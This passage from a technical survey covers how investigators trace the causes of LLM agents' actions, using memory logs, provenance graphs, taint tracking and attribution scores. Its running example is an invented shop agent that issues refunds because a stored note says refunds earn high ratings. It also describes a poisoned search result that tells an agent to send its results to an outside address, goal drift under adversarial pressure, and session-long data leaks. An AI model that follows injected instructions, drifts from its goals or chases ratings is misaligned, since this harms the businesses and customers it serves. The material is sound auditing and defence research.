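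In these runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules from the summary can't explain why it started. Salle and colleagues point out that the cheating may even contribute to the loss, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it. An investigator should check which came first before blaming the summary.

### Errors that are stored and reused

Shao and colleagues' service agent got worse after storing one highly rated refund, an example of an error that persists after the run in which it occurred. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, measured how long such an error lasts. They planted a false statement in the third turn of a conversation and followed it for twelve more turns. They compared four versions, in which the error could enter the agent's memory, the simulated user's next question, both or neither.

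With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and both routes open, the error raised the share of ordinary answers containing it by 58 percentage points in the next turn, but by only 4 points after twelve turns. It lasted longer in the memory and in replies to direct questions about the fact. Someone who read only the recent answers might conclude that the error was gone when it was still in the memory.

Repairing the conversation after three turns removed 27.5% of the remaining effect, repairing the memory removed 70.2%, and repairing both removed 98.3%. A session record therefore needs the state of the memory at each run as well as the messages. These figures don't measure how often agents store errors, because the models were small and the researchers kept only cases where the error had entered memory.

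A memory log would often lead to the record that caused a wrong answer. *MemDoctor* (2026) altered values in an agent's records, which raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the altered record. The increase was 68 points when nothing else in the agent's memory supported the right answer, but only 10 when something did.

Deleting the bad item may not be enough. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent retrieves a flawed record as an example, follows it, and stores the resulting run as a new example. Ruhan Wang and colleagues extend this to rules that an agent derives from its past runs. If the refund agent works under note 17 for a month and someone then deletes the note, the agent can derive the same rule again from that month of well-rated refunds. The new rule would have a new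 identifier and no recorded link to the old one. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the identifiers of all retrieved rules attached to each run's record, even after deleting the rules.

Their experiments are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Agents that discarded derived guidance after each task outperformed agents that stored it by 28 percentage points in one setting and 3 in another. But stored guidance may simply be a poor match for new tasks, and the links they found between earlier and later rules are only associations.

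### Drift and requests built up over several turns

An agent can also gradually drift from its instructions, with no single event to find. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals over more than 100,000 tokens of context. All the agents drifted to some degree, and more strongly under adversarial pressure. The researchers also found signs that agents deep into a long context increasingly continue earlier patterns. Drift is therefore hard to spot by comparing each run with the previous one, because neighbouring runs look alike. A reviewer should compare every run with the original instruction and any changes the user has since made to it.

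In other cases, every run complies with the rules but the session as a whole doesn't. An employee might ask an agent to read a salary table, later to read a list of project staff, and finally to write a note for an outside contractor that draws on both. The last request can look harmless to a reviewer who sees only the most recent document. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests a checker that lists every source the agent has read in the session and works out who may see the combination. Across 599 traces, the checker raised five false alarms and missed 37 violations that human reviewers had found. In the cases designed to be risky, leaks that built up over a session were one of the two main kinds of violation it missed. The paper concludes that more complex cases need a provenance graph of the whole session, since a flat list doesn't show which source went into which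 message.

### What session records cost

Volume grows faster than the conversation does. If each of $n$ model calls adds $c$ tokens to the history and the tracing software stores every full prompt, the total is

$$c + 2c + \cdots + nc = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If 100 calls each add 1,000 tokens, the final history has 100,000 tokens, but the stored prompts total about 5 million because each one repeats the earlier history. Storing each message once and recording each prompt as a list of references to messages removes most of this repetition. But the software must then record every compaction and edit to the history, or the rebuilt prompts will be wrong.

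Sessions often have no clear end. OpenAI's example session is listed as idle after its only turn, and a new message would start another. A programmer can reopen a pull request after months. Any check run at the end of a session therefore needs an arbitrary cut-off, such as a day without activity, and a pattern that develops slowly can continue past it. Exports can also be incomplete, because OpenAI builds traces only after a turn ends and an export contains only the traces ready at that moment.

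When agents share memory, it is harder to tell whose record something is. If ten service agents use one memory store, two of them can change the same note within a second, so the log of each retrieval must include the exact version returned. Explaining one customer's refund may also mean opening the conversations of the customers behind notes 9 and 12, which raises questions about privacy and how long the shop may keep those conversations. If the shop has already deleted them, the record goes back only to the two short notes that an agent wrote about them.

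## Building a graph of what depended on what

The log shows the sequence in which note 17, the order status and the refund appeared. An analyst converts it into a provenance graph to find out which earlier items could have affected the refund.

### Entities, activities and agents

The usual starting point is W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a general data model that covers paintings and cars as well as software. It has three kinds of node. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document or a tool result. An *activity*, such as a tool call, happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. PROV's agents include people, companies and running software, so the term is much broader than "AI agent".

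PROV's basic relations connect these nodes. An activity *used* an entity or *generated* one, one entity *was derived from* another, and one activity *was informed by* another if it used something the other had generated.

Converting a log into a graph means splitting its records. The refund span holds the call, its arguments and its result. In the graph, these become three nodes: the refund request (an entity), the call that used it (an activity), and the confirmation that the call generated (another entity). Each node is either an entity or an activity, not both. By Wang and colleagues' test, an entity has content that a reader can compare with other content, whereas an activity has an actor and a time interval.

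W3C warns that an activity's output doesn't necessarily derive from everything the activity used. For example, a painter may mix some paint and never apply it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting doesn't derive from that paint. A chain of use and generation is therefore necessary for derivation but not sufficient, and PROV doesn't specify how to establish that derivation occurred.

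### Nine relations and the evidence for each

Wang and colleagues keep three of PROV's relations (use, generate and derive), strengthen four others, and add two that PROV lacks (support and contradict). They group the nine relations into four families by the evidence that establishes them.

| Family | Relation | Holds when | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | An item's content gives good reason for a claim or step | The order status supports "your parcel is delayed" |
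| | Contradict | Two contents cannot both be true | "In transit" and a courier's report, from the same minute, that the parcel is lost |
| | Invalidate | Later evidence makes a claim, memory item or step unusable | A delivery scan invalidates a planned call to chase the parcel |
| Content derivation | Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | Note 17 derives from notes 9 and 12 |
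| Causal dependence | Trigger | A step happened because of the item or an earlier step | Perhaps note 17 triggered the refund |
| | Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without the item or an earlier step | The refund call depends on the order record for its details |
| Procedural dependence | Use | The software supplied an item to a step | Step 4 used note 17 |
| | Generate | A step produced an item | Step 5 generated the confirmation |
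| | Update | A new version replaces an old one in the same place | The order's refund field changes from "none" to "40.00" |

An annotator can judge **semantic support** by reading only the contents of the two items, but has to take dates into account. "In transit" on Monday and "delivered" on Thursday don't contradict each other, because both can be true. Contradiction is symmetric, so it doesn't show which item to believe. To record that one item invalidates another, the annotator must also establish that the new evidence came later and is at least as authoritative as what the old item was based on.

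Identifying **content derivation** requires comparing two pieces of content to see whether one is a copy, summary, translation or other reworking of the other. Content can derive from a source that doesn't support it. The clean-up job produced note 17, "Refunds earn high ratings", from two notes about lost parcels, so note 17 derives from them, but a strict annotator would probably find that two such cases don't support so general a rule. If the graph used a single relation for both derivation and support, it could not represent this error.

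Testing whether a step causally depends on an item usually requires rerunning the agent without that item. An item that only makes the step happen earlier or later doesn't trigger it.

An analyst can read most **procedural dependence** from the log, but has to infer update edges if the memory store doesn't keep versions. The clean-up job wrote note 17 under a new identifier, so the graph has derive edges but no update edge. If the job had overwritten note 12, the graph would have both.

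This division affects what developers should spend money on. Finer logging, down to individual tokens, gives more detail about use and generation but cannot establish causes or reasons. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging at the step level and spending the rest of the budget on making the agent rerunnable and on a procedure for judging support. They also acknowledge that their vocabulary has no relation linking an action to the policy that authorized it. The shop's graph could record that a policy page supports a refund, but not directly that the page authorized it.

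### Tracing backwards from the refund

In the procedural part of the refund graph below, "instructions" means the standing instructions and tool descriptions, and "order record" means the order system's response at step 3.

| Step | Items used | Item generated |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Memory read | Question | Note 17, as retrieved |
| 2. Model call | Instructions, question, note 17 | Lookup request |
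| 3. Tool call | Lookup request | Order record |
| 4. Model call | Instructions, question, note 17, lookup request, order record | Refund request |
| 5. Tool call | Refund request | Confirmation |
| 6. Model call | All seven items above | Final message |

A backward search starts at the refund call and repeatedly looks up what each step used and which step generated it:

1. The refund call used the refund request, which step 4 generated.
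2. Step 4 used the instructions, the question, note 17, the lookup request and the order record.
3. Step 3 generated the order record from the lookup request, which step 2 generated from the instructions, the question and note 17.
4. Step 1 retrieved note 17 in response to the question.
5. The instructions and the question came from outside the run, so the search stops there. With the memory log, it can continue from note 17 to the clean-up job, notes 9 and 12, and the two runs that wrote them.

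Within the run, the search returns everything recorded before the refund: six items and four earlier steps. It omits only the confirmation and the final message, which did not exist yet.

The cause is the way the agent loop works. Every model call receives the whole context, so a use edge runs from each model call to every item in it. Suppose the first prompt counts as one item and each pass through the loop adds two, a request and a result. The $k$-th model call then uses $2k-1$ items, and $n$ calls produce

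$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(2k-1) = n^2$$

use edges. A run with 100 model calls has 10,000 of them, and the last call alone used 199 items. Compaction doesn't shorten the list of candidates, because the model call that wrote the summary used the history it replaced.

Security researchers have the same problem when they attach labels such as "untrusted" or "confidential" to data and follow the labels through a program. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), nobody yet knows how to pass labels through a language model precisely, so for now the output has to carry every label in the input. If the shop marks customers' messages as untrusted, every later request by the model in that conversation becomes untrusted too. A rule against refunds based on untrusted data would then block all refunds, including justified ones.

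The search is more useful for ruling out causes. W3C points out that an entity could not have affected an activity before the activity began to use it. In OpenAI's example with two sub-agents, the documents that sub-agent B fetched could not have affected sub-agent A's command unless something passed from B to A. This reasoning depends on a complete log, since a shared file that nobody recorded could also have connected the two sub-agents.

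The remaining items are candidates for influence, and Wang and colleagues label a similar case separately. When content could have flowed from an item to a claim or final answer through recorded steps, but the graph has no support or invalidate edge between them, a program adds a *support-candidate* edge. It would add one from note 17 to the final message. The label is meant to keep a later reader from assuming that the note supported the message just because it was available.

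### PROV-AGENT, an implemented schema

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended PROV with types for AI agents and built software that records the graph while the agents run. An AI agent is a kind of PROV agent, tool executions and model calls are activities, and prompts, responses and data from the surrounding work are entities. Developers add a one-line marker to each tool function and wrap the model in a recording layer. Flowcept, an open-source provenance system, then records inputs and outputs and links each tool execution to the model calls that informed it.

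One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer of metal, a physics model predicts the effects of possible settings, another program scores them, and a tool prompts GPT-4o to choose one. The choice for one layer becomes an input to the choice for the next, so an error can spread through the rest of the print. An engineer can use the graph to trace a strange choice back to its prompt, response and sensor data, or forward to later layers.

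The forward search follows use and generation links, and each layer's decision uses the previous one. The search therefore reaches every later layer, whether or not the decision mattered there, and a print can have thousands of layers. Souza and colleagues describe the search as showing how a decision influenced later work, but it does not separate the layers the decision affected from the rest. The evaluation is also preliminary. The researchers demonstrated five kinds of query on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development. They did not measure how often the queries led to the true source of an error.

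### Matching tool arguments to earlier outputs

An analyst can narrow the candidates by searching the earlier items for the values in a tool call. The refund request contains an order number, 5512, and an amount, 40.00. Suppose the full order record, shortened in the span tree, includes both. The order number also appears in the lookup request, so the model could have taken it from either place. The amount appears only in the order record, so the analyst can reasonably infer that the model took it from there.

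The method assumes that the model copied the value and that the value is distinctive. A match on 5512 is stronger evidence than a match on "1" or "true". If the agent had refunded half the price, the refund of 20.00 might have matched nothing, or an unrelated delivery fee.

A bigger problem is that matching removes note 17 from the list, because the note shares no value with the refund request. Matching can find where an action's details came from, but it misses any item that caused the action without contributing details.

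*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) separates four audit questions: where a tool's arguments came from, what policy was behind an action, how a failure spread, and where unsafe behaviour originated. The paper criticizes methods that pick a single primary component for each action. In the refund run, the order record may be the best answer to where the amount came from, and note 17 the best answer to why there was a refund at all.

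### Tracking the flow of marked data

*Taint tracking* marks data from certain sources and checks whether it reaches sensitive operations, called sinks. This works in ordinary programs because a tracker can follow a value from one memory location to another, but a language model may paraphrase the marked text or act on it without repeating any of it.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present NeuroTaint, a tool that examines an agent's log after the run. It works in three stages:

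1. It builds a provenance graph from the log and stores the marks along with any memory items, so that they survive into later sessions.
2. When the agent calls a sink, it compares the call's arguments with the marked sources, using both shared words and similarity of meaning.
3. If it finds no similar content, it removes or changes the source and asks whether the call would still have happened. These queries average 457 tokens, so they are probably questions to an auditing model and not full reruns of the agent.

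One of their test cases shows why the third stage is needed. A poisoned search result contains an instruction for the agent to send all its results to an outside address before running any code. The agent then calls a different tool from the one it would normally use. Knowing which tools ran, or which text they received, doesn't establish that the search result caused the switch.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. It achieved an F1 score of 0.928, against 0.522 for FIDES, which tracks labels along known paths between tools. (F1 combines the share of reported flows that are real with the share of real flows that are reported.) FIDES flags the path when an agent reads a web page and then writes a report, but it would also flag that path when the research is harmless. The comparison somewhat favours NeuroTaint, because its developers wrote the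 benchmark around the kinds of flow they had designed the system to detect.

If the shop listed memory as a source and refunds as a sink, NeuroTaint would find little similarity between note 17 and the refund's arguments and go on to the third stage, which might identify the note. It would examine the order record only if the shop had marked that as a source too. The shop therefore does much of the narrowing before the investigation, when it decides which data is suspicious. The method also needs a full log, including the model's reasoning text, which some providers withhold.

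### Rebuilding a causal graph from logs

*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) ranks the steps returned by a backward search through a failed run with several agents. The goal is to find the root cause, defined as the earliest decision whose correction would have prevented the error.

AgentTrace turns each action into a node and draws three kinds of edge. Sequential edges connect consecutive actions by the same agent, communication edges connect the sending of a message to its receipt, and data edges connect an action that produced a variable to one that used it. From the step where the error appeared, the program searches back through up to ten levels of edges. It then scores each step $v$ it has found:

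$$\text{score}(v) = 0.70\,P + 0.20\,S + 0.05\,C + 0.03\,F + 0.02\,E$$

$P$ covers the step's position in the run, and $S$ covers its connections in the graph. $C$ covers features of the text, such as the words "error" and "maybe". $F$ covers changes of agent and the agent's role, and $E$ covers expressed confidence. Each is an average of features scaled from 0 to 1. Wang chose the weights using 50 scenarios kept apart from the main test.

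The test used 550 artificial runs of 8 to 15 actions, in ten fields such as software development and customer service. Each run had one bug planted at a known step. AgentTrace ranked that step first in 94.9% of runs, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4 and 9.1% for random choice. It took 0.12 seconds per run, compared with 8.3 seconds for GPT-4. The GPT-4 version was from June 2023 and had to answer with only a step number, so the comparison is a poor guide to what current models can do.

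Most of AgentTrace's accuracy comes from using each step's position. It found 87.3% of the bugs using position features alone, but only 34.5% using the graph's connections alone. Position is informative in this benchmark because Wang planted 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3. Wang replies that early planning errors affect everything after them in many deployed systems. The full method also found 92.7% of the bugs at step 7 or later, so it does more than pick an early step. But it hasn't been tested on real failures, so nobody knows how well these results would carry over.

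The printed formula also doesn't fully explain the 87.3% result. Two of the four position features are a step's place in the log and one minus that place. Once scaled, they add up to 1 for every step, so together they cannot favour one step over another. The other two, distance from the error and depth in the graph, cancel in the same way when the graph is a simple chain. The result must therefore come from branches in the graphs or from something in the released code that the paper doesn't describe.

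The edges are weak evidence that one step caused another. In the test graphs, 61% of edges were sequential and only 12% were data edges. A sequential edge records that one action by an agent came after another, which Wang and colleagues do not count as a relation. AgentTrace also assumes that the log is accurate, that the error is visible and that it has a single root cause. In 12 of the 28 cases AgentTrace got wrong, more than one step was a plausible cause.

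The refund run has no error for the search to start from. An investigator could start it from the refund itself, but the run is a chain of steps by one agent, so the search would again return all four earlier steps. Their ranking would depend on weights that Wang fitted to planted bugs.

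## Scoring which earlier content made an action more likely

A backward search through the refund run's provenance graph returns everything the agent had read before it acted. An analyst can rank those items using a language model's probabilities. Keeping the recorded run fixed, the analyst gives the model different parts of it and computes how likely the refund would be each time. This gives each item an *attribution score*, which estimates how much the item contributed to the action.

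### The probability of a recorded action

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The same calculation works on text that already exists. If the action $a$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_m$ and the context is $C$, then

$$\log p(a \mid C) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(y_t \mid C, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The model receives the context followed by the action, and the software reads off the probability of each token in the action without generating any new text. Each context takes one pass through the model. With natural logarithms, a log probability of 0 means certainty and −2.0 means about 13.5%. An increase of 1 means the action is about 2.7 times as likely.

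The analyst first has to decide what counts as the action. The refund call has a tool name and arguments, including the amount, 40.00, which appears only in the order record. The complete call is therefore very unlikely before the agent has read that record, whatever made it choose a refund. Scoring only the choice of the refund tool, as the figures below do, is a better way to find out why the agent chose a refund.

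### Adding one item at a time

Incremental scoring follows the run from its beginning. The model receives the first item, then the first two, and so on, and each item's score is the change in log-probability when it arrives:

$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1})$$

Here are invented figures for the refund run, with the order lookup and its result treated as one item:

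| Last item in the context | Log-probability of a refund | Probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | −9.0 | 0.01% | none |
| Customer's question | −7.5 | 0.06% | 1.5 |
| Note 17 | −2.0 | 13.5% | 5.5 |
| Order status | −1.8 | 16.5% | 0.2 |

The note has a gain of 5.5, so it made the refund about 245 times as likely. The three gains add up to 7.2, which is the total rise in log-probability from −9.0 to −1.8. The system prompt has no gain because nothing comes before it. A gain can also be negative. If the agent had read a rule that only lost parcels qualify for refunds, the log-probability might have fallen.

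A large gain doesn't mean the action became probable. A rise from −15.0 to −9.5 is also a gain of 5.5, but it leaves the refund's probability below 0.01%. Even with the full history in the table, the model would choose a refund only about one time in six. The note's score explains why a refund became a realistic possibility, but not why the model sampled it in this run.

Scoring the whole call would change the ranking. Suppose the amount alone had a log-probability of −6.0 before the order record and −0.1 after it. That difference of 5.9 would raise the order record's score from 0.2 to 6.1, above the note's, because the score would mostly reflect where the amount came from.

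### Removing one item at a time

Leave-one-out scoring starts from the full context of $n$ items and deletes one of them:

$$\ell_i = \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_n) - \log p(a \mid C_1, \ldots, C_{i-1}, C_{i+1}, \ldots, C_n)$$

If the refund's log-probability were −6.9 without note 17, the note would score 5.1. Without the order status, the log-probability would be −2.0, as in the third row of the table, because the order status is the last item and deleting it leaves only the context that came before it. The last item before an action therefore gets the same score under both methods.

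Incremental scoring and leave-one-out can give an earlier item very different scores. Incremental scoring measures what the item added when it arrived, while leave-one-out measures how much the action still depends on it at the end. Suppose the model had written at step 2, "Refunds usually please customers, but I should check the order first." Deleting note 17 would leave that sentence in place, and the refund might stay almost as likely. Agents often restate what they have read, so an item that started a line of reasoning can still get a low leave-one-out score.

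### When either of two notes would have been enough

Suppose the memory store also returns note 23, "Customers with late parcels are happiest after a refund", and that either note alone would make a refund likely. With note 17 first, the invented log-probabilities of a refund are −7.5 after the question, −2.0 after note 17, −1.9 after note 23 and −1.7 after the order status. Note 17 raises the log-probability by 5.5, and note 23 raises it by only 0.1. If the store had returned the notes in the opposite order, these two increases would have been swapped. Memory stores usually sort by relevance to the query, so a small difference in search scores could determine which note appears responsible for the refund.

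Leave-one-out gives each note a score of only 0.1, because deleting either one lowers the log-probability from −1.7 to −1.8. Deleting both lowers it to −7.3. A shop that relied on these scores would conclude that the notes hardly mattered, and one that deleted only the first note would continue to issue refunds.

*MeClear* (2026), which presents a method for clearing harmful memories from agents, proves that this problem occurs when two memories do the same damage whether one or both are present. Removing only one changes nothing, and adding them in sequence attributes all the damage to the first. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids both outcomes by averaging each item's contribution over every order in which the items could be added. In the refund example, each note contributes 5.5 in one order and 0.1 in the other, so each gets a score of 2.8.

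*TracLLM* (2025) presents a method for finding the texts in a long prompt that led to an output, and proves that the Shapley value of these texts stays above zero in two cases. If any one of several texts would be enough, each makes a difference in the orders where it comes before the others. If the output needs all of them, each makes a difference in the orders where it comes after the others. The drawback is that a run with 40 items has about a trillion possible subsets, so in practice software has to estimate the average from a sample.

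Leave-one-out can also assign too little credit when nothing is duplicated. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which three agents had reference contributions of 3, 11 and 0. Leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0, because part of the credit depended on how the agents worked together.

Redundant information is common enough to affect these scores. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested questions about long documents in which another page repeated the relevant fact. For 41–56% of these questions, hiding only the original passage made it seem unnecessary, but hiding every copy changed the answer. A model may also know the fact from its training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) used leave-one-out to distinguish sources a model had relied on from those it had only cited. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the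 method scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models.

An analyst can respond by deleting groups of items, but has to know which ones belong together. The provenance graph can help identify these groups. For example, notes 17 and 23 are good candidates to delete together if both derive from notes 9 and 12.

### Scoring sentences by drop and hold

An item such as a long email may contain only one sentence that matters. Qian and colleagues therefore score a run in two stages. They first compute the incremental gain of each component, meaning one observation or one action. Within the components that gain the most, they then compute two scores for each sentence $s$. Here $C$ is the run up to and including the component that contains $s$, and $C \setminus s$ is the same context without the sentence:

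$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C)$$

The drop is a leave-one-out score for a sentence and estimates whether the action needed it. The hold estimates whether the sentence would be enough by itself. It is usually negative, since a single sentence rarely makes an action as likely as the full context does. Qian and colleagues rank sentences by the sum of the two scores. The term $\log p(a \mid C)$ cancels in that sum, which leaves

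$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

The combined score thus compares the sentence alone with everything except the sentence. This helps when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose that one memory read returns notes 17 and 23 and an irrelevant third sentence, and that the refund then has a log-probability of −1.9. Again with invented figures:

| Sentence | Without it | With it alone | Drop | Hold | Sum |
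|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 17 | −2.0 | −4.0 | 0.1 | −2.1 | −2.0 |
| Note 23 | −2.0 | −4.2 | 0.1 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| "This customer prefers email." | −1.9 | −12.0 | 0.0 | −10.1 | −10.1 |

The three sentences have nearly the same drop scores, but the sums for both notes are far higher than the sum for the irrelevant sentence. But the first stage still has the problem. If the notes arrived as separate components, the second would gain almost nothing, so the analyst might never examine its sentences.

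High hold scores can also be misleading. *Learning What Matters* (2026) found that when most of a chain of evidence is hidden, a model often copies the only value it can still see. If the target were the complete refund call, a sentence containing 40.00 could get a high hold score because the context contained no other amount.

### Eight constructed trajectories

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight trajectories, seven they designed themselves and one from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. Three trajectories centre on memory and five on tools, and the agent behaves properly in four of the eight. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, produced all the trajectories and also computed the probabilities used in the scores.

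In a case that closely resembles the refund story, a family's financial assistant has instructions to be extremely frugal. The user ignores its advice to look at cheaper options, buys an expensive gaming laptop, and reports a month later that the laptop has helped them earn $800. The user then asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, and the assistant recommends it. The user's report about the laptop has the highest gain of any component. Within that report, the sentence about earning $800 ranks first, followed by one saying that high-quality tools can save and make money.

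Qian and colleagues conclude that a single success drove the recommendation. The scores are good evidence that the report made the recommendation more likely, but a laptop's earnings are a poor reason to buy a chair. In another case, news of a heavy rainstorm led the agent to move a delivery from the front door to the garage, as its instructions required. The top-scoring sentences recorded the heavy rain and the high risk, which were good reasons for the move.

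The GAIA case also shows that a sentence can score highly without giving a reason for the action. The agent wrongly answered "Belarus", and an early list of search results containing a Belarusian entry scored highest. The next component also scored highly, but in several of its top sentences the agent wrote that it had not yet found the answer. These sentences may have scored well because they kept the model on the same subject, or because they made it more likely to guess.

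To compare their method with others, Qian and colleagues had five people independently mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept only the sentences that all five marked. Their method ranked one of these first in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. ContextCite deletes random parts of a context many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting probabilities. The percentages fit 16 scored components, which would mean 15 correct against 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison also tests only how sentences are ranked within components that the first stage had already selected, so it doesn't measure how often that stage selects the right ones.

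### A benchmark of 1,351 trajectories

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They collected 1,351 trajectories from AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in the data that agents read, and from two parts of a security benchmark called Agent3Sigma. Each trajectory ends in a *task-aligned* action that advances the user's task, an unsafe action, or a refusal, and has one earlier component labelled as the main cause of that behaviour.

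Chen and colleagues scored 1,349 of the trajectories with both methods. Incremental scoring ranked the labelled cause first in 36.9% of them, and leave-one-out scoring did so in 53.7%. The table breaks down these results by behaviour and by whether the cause came immediately before the action. The four distance figures in the last row are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Behaviour | Incremental: all | Cause just before | Cause further back | Leave-one-out: all | Cause just before | Cause further back |
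|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | 62.1% | 100% | 46.9% | 37.2% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe | 34.1% | 41.3% | 30.1% | 54.1% | 85.2% | 36.8% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 18.0% | 12.7% | 69.7% | 94.6% | 44.6% |
| All | 36.9% | 45.4% | 31.7% | 53.7% | 92.4% | 30.1% |

The better method depends on the behaviour. Incremental scoring does much better on task-aligned actions, and leave-one-out does far better on refusals. Task-aligned actions are the hardest of the three kinds to attribute under leave-one-out, although Chen and colleagues write that these actions are consistently easier to attribute than the other two kinds.

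Repetition probably explains much of the result for task-aligned actions. The main cause of these actions is often the user's original request, and later components repeat its names, dates and aims. Deleting the request therefore changes little, but incremental scoring measures its effect before the repetitions are added. The two perfect scores mean little, because in those 117 trajectories usually only the system prompt and the user's instruction came before the action.

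Refusals need a different explanation. In half of them, the labelled cause came immediately before the refusal, so both methods gave it the same score, except that Chen and colleagues average leave-one-out scores over the action's tokens, which doesn't affect the ranking. Incremental scoring can miss such a cause only if an earlier component has a larger gain. An early message could have one by making any reply in the same language and style more likely. The rankings are consistent with this, as the average of one divided by the cause's rank was 0.505 for refusals, close to the 0.5 that would result if the cause always ranked second.

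Both methods are less accurate when the cause is further from the action, and leave-one-out is more accurate overall only because it does better on causes just before the action. For earlier causes, the two methods are about equally accurate, at 31.7% and 30.1%. Always naming the last component before the action would have been right in 37.9% of the trajectories, slightly more often than incremental scoring. These methods are therefore least reliable in long runs whose cause is many steps back, which is where an investigator most needs help.

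For some unsafe actions, Chen and colleagues also labelled an *attack chain*, the components that spread the attacker's influence, and an *execution chain*, the components that carried out the harm. Leave-one-out was better at finding execution chains in all three sources. In AgentDojo, its three highest-scoring components included an average of 80% of the labelled execution chain, compared with 42% for incremental scoring. Incremental scoring was better at finding attack chains in both parts of Agent3Sigma, but not in AgentDojo. These results give analysts some reason to use both methods when they want to find both the origin of an unsafe action and the steps that carried it out, although only 127 trajectories had a labelled attack chain.

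### Scoring one model's actions with another

Many companies offer their models only through an API, which often does not return probabilities for text that the customer supplies. An analyst outside the company then cannot compute these scores with the model that took the action. The analyst can instead run the agent again many times and count how often it repeats the action, or compute the scores with a different model, called a proxy, whose probabilities are available.

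Chen and colleagues don't name the model that computed their probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether it was the model that had acted. This is a serious gap, because the choice of proxy can change the results a great deal. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* includes a test of three small open models on actions by GPT-4.1, using 1,041 audit questions with labelled sources:

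| Proxy model | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 45.2% | 25.9% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 32.5% | 0.1% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 34.3% | 6.5% |

The percentages show how often each method ranked the labelled source first. Every row used the same trajectories, but incremental scoring was right about a quarter of the time with one proxy and almost never with another. The test also put both methods at a disadvantage, because they give the same ranking whatever the auditor asks about an action.

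For each question, the paper's own method generates an alternative to the recorded action that lacks the part the auditor asked about. For the refund, this could be continuing without a refund, or refunding without committing to the amount of 40.00. The software then scores the proxy's preference between the action and the alternative, and computes how sensitive that score is to each earlier token. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the model, whereas leave-one-out needed an average of 41 forward passes. With three proxies and a fourth model to settle disagreements, the method found the labelled source for 64.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it for 60.4% by reading the trajectory and the question.

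It did much worse than Claude on questions about where a value came from, scoring 36.5% against 67.7%. In 73% of its errors on these questions, it chose a later mention of the value instead of its first appearance.

A proxy can find the labelled sources without imitating the acting model. When the acting model was Qwen3.5-9B, two Granite models reproduced its actions much less often than Qwen did, but ranked the labelled sources higher. The paper treats this as support for using proxies. But the labels describe what a reader can see in the trajectory, which the paper explicitly separates from causes inside the acting model. If high ratings had an unusually strong effect on the refund agent's model, a proxy less affected by them might raise the refund's log-probability only from −7.5 to −6.8 on reading note 17. The analyst would then measure a gain of 0.7, when the acting model's gain was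 5.5.

### Contexts that no agent would meet

Both methods measure the model's probabilities in unusual contexts. Incremental scoring includes contexts such as a system prompt with no question after it. Leave-one-out can leave a tool's result without the call that produced it, or an answer without its question. The training data probably contained few such texts, so a change in probability may be due to the broken format.

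Removing the question disrupts the output whatever the evidence says, according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), so deletion can give the question nearly all the credit even when the useful information is in other text. The system prompt would cause the same problem in the refund run because it describes the refund tool. Without the prompt, the model could hardly call the tool, so the prompt would get a very high score even though it doesn't explain why this customer received a refund.

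Some of this damage is avoidable. Chen and colleagues treat each tool call and its result as one component, so neither appears without the other. An analyst can also replace an item instead of deleting it, for example by swapping note 17 for a note of similar length about packaging. The score then also depends on the replacement. A note saying that refunds annoy customers would make note 17 appear more influential than a neutral note would.

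### Labels that are themselves judgements

The accuracy figures above measure how well the scores match labels that reflect a judgment about what caused each action. For the 1,351 trajectories, a language model chose the main causes. A program then checked that each cause came before the action, and a language model reviewed whether the label made sense. Labels that failed either check went back to a language model for repair. Chen and colleagues list human review among their contributions, but the procedure they describe doesn't include it. They also acknowledge that some trajectories may have other plausible explanations.

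Human reviewers for *Auditing Agent Actions* flagged 246 of its 1,396 labels (17.6%). In each case they found another plausible source, not a clear mistake. Removing the flagged labels did not change the outcome of the paper's main comparisons between methods, so the disagreement matters less for ranking methods than for deciding what caused a particular action.

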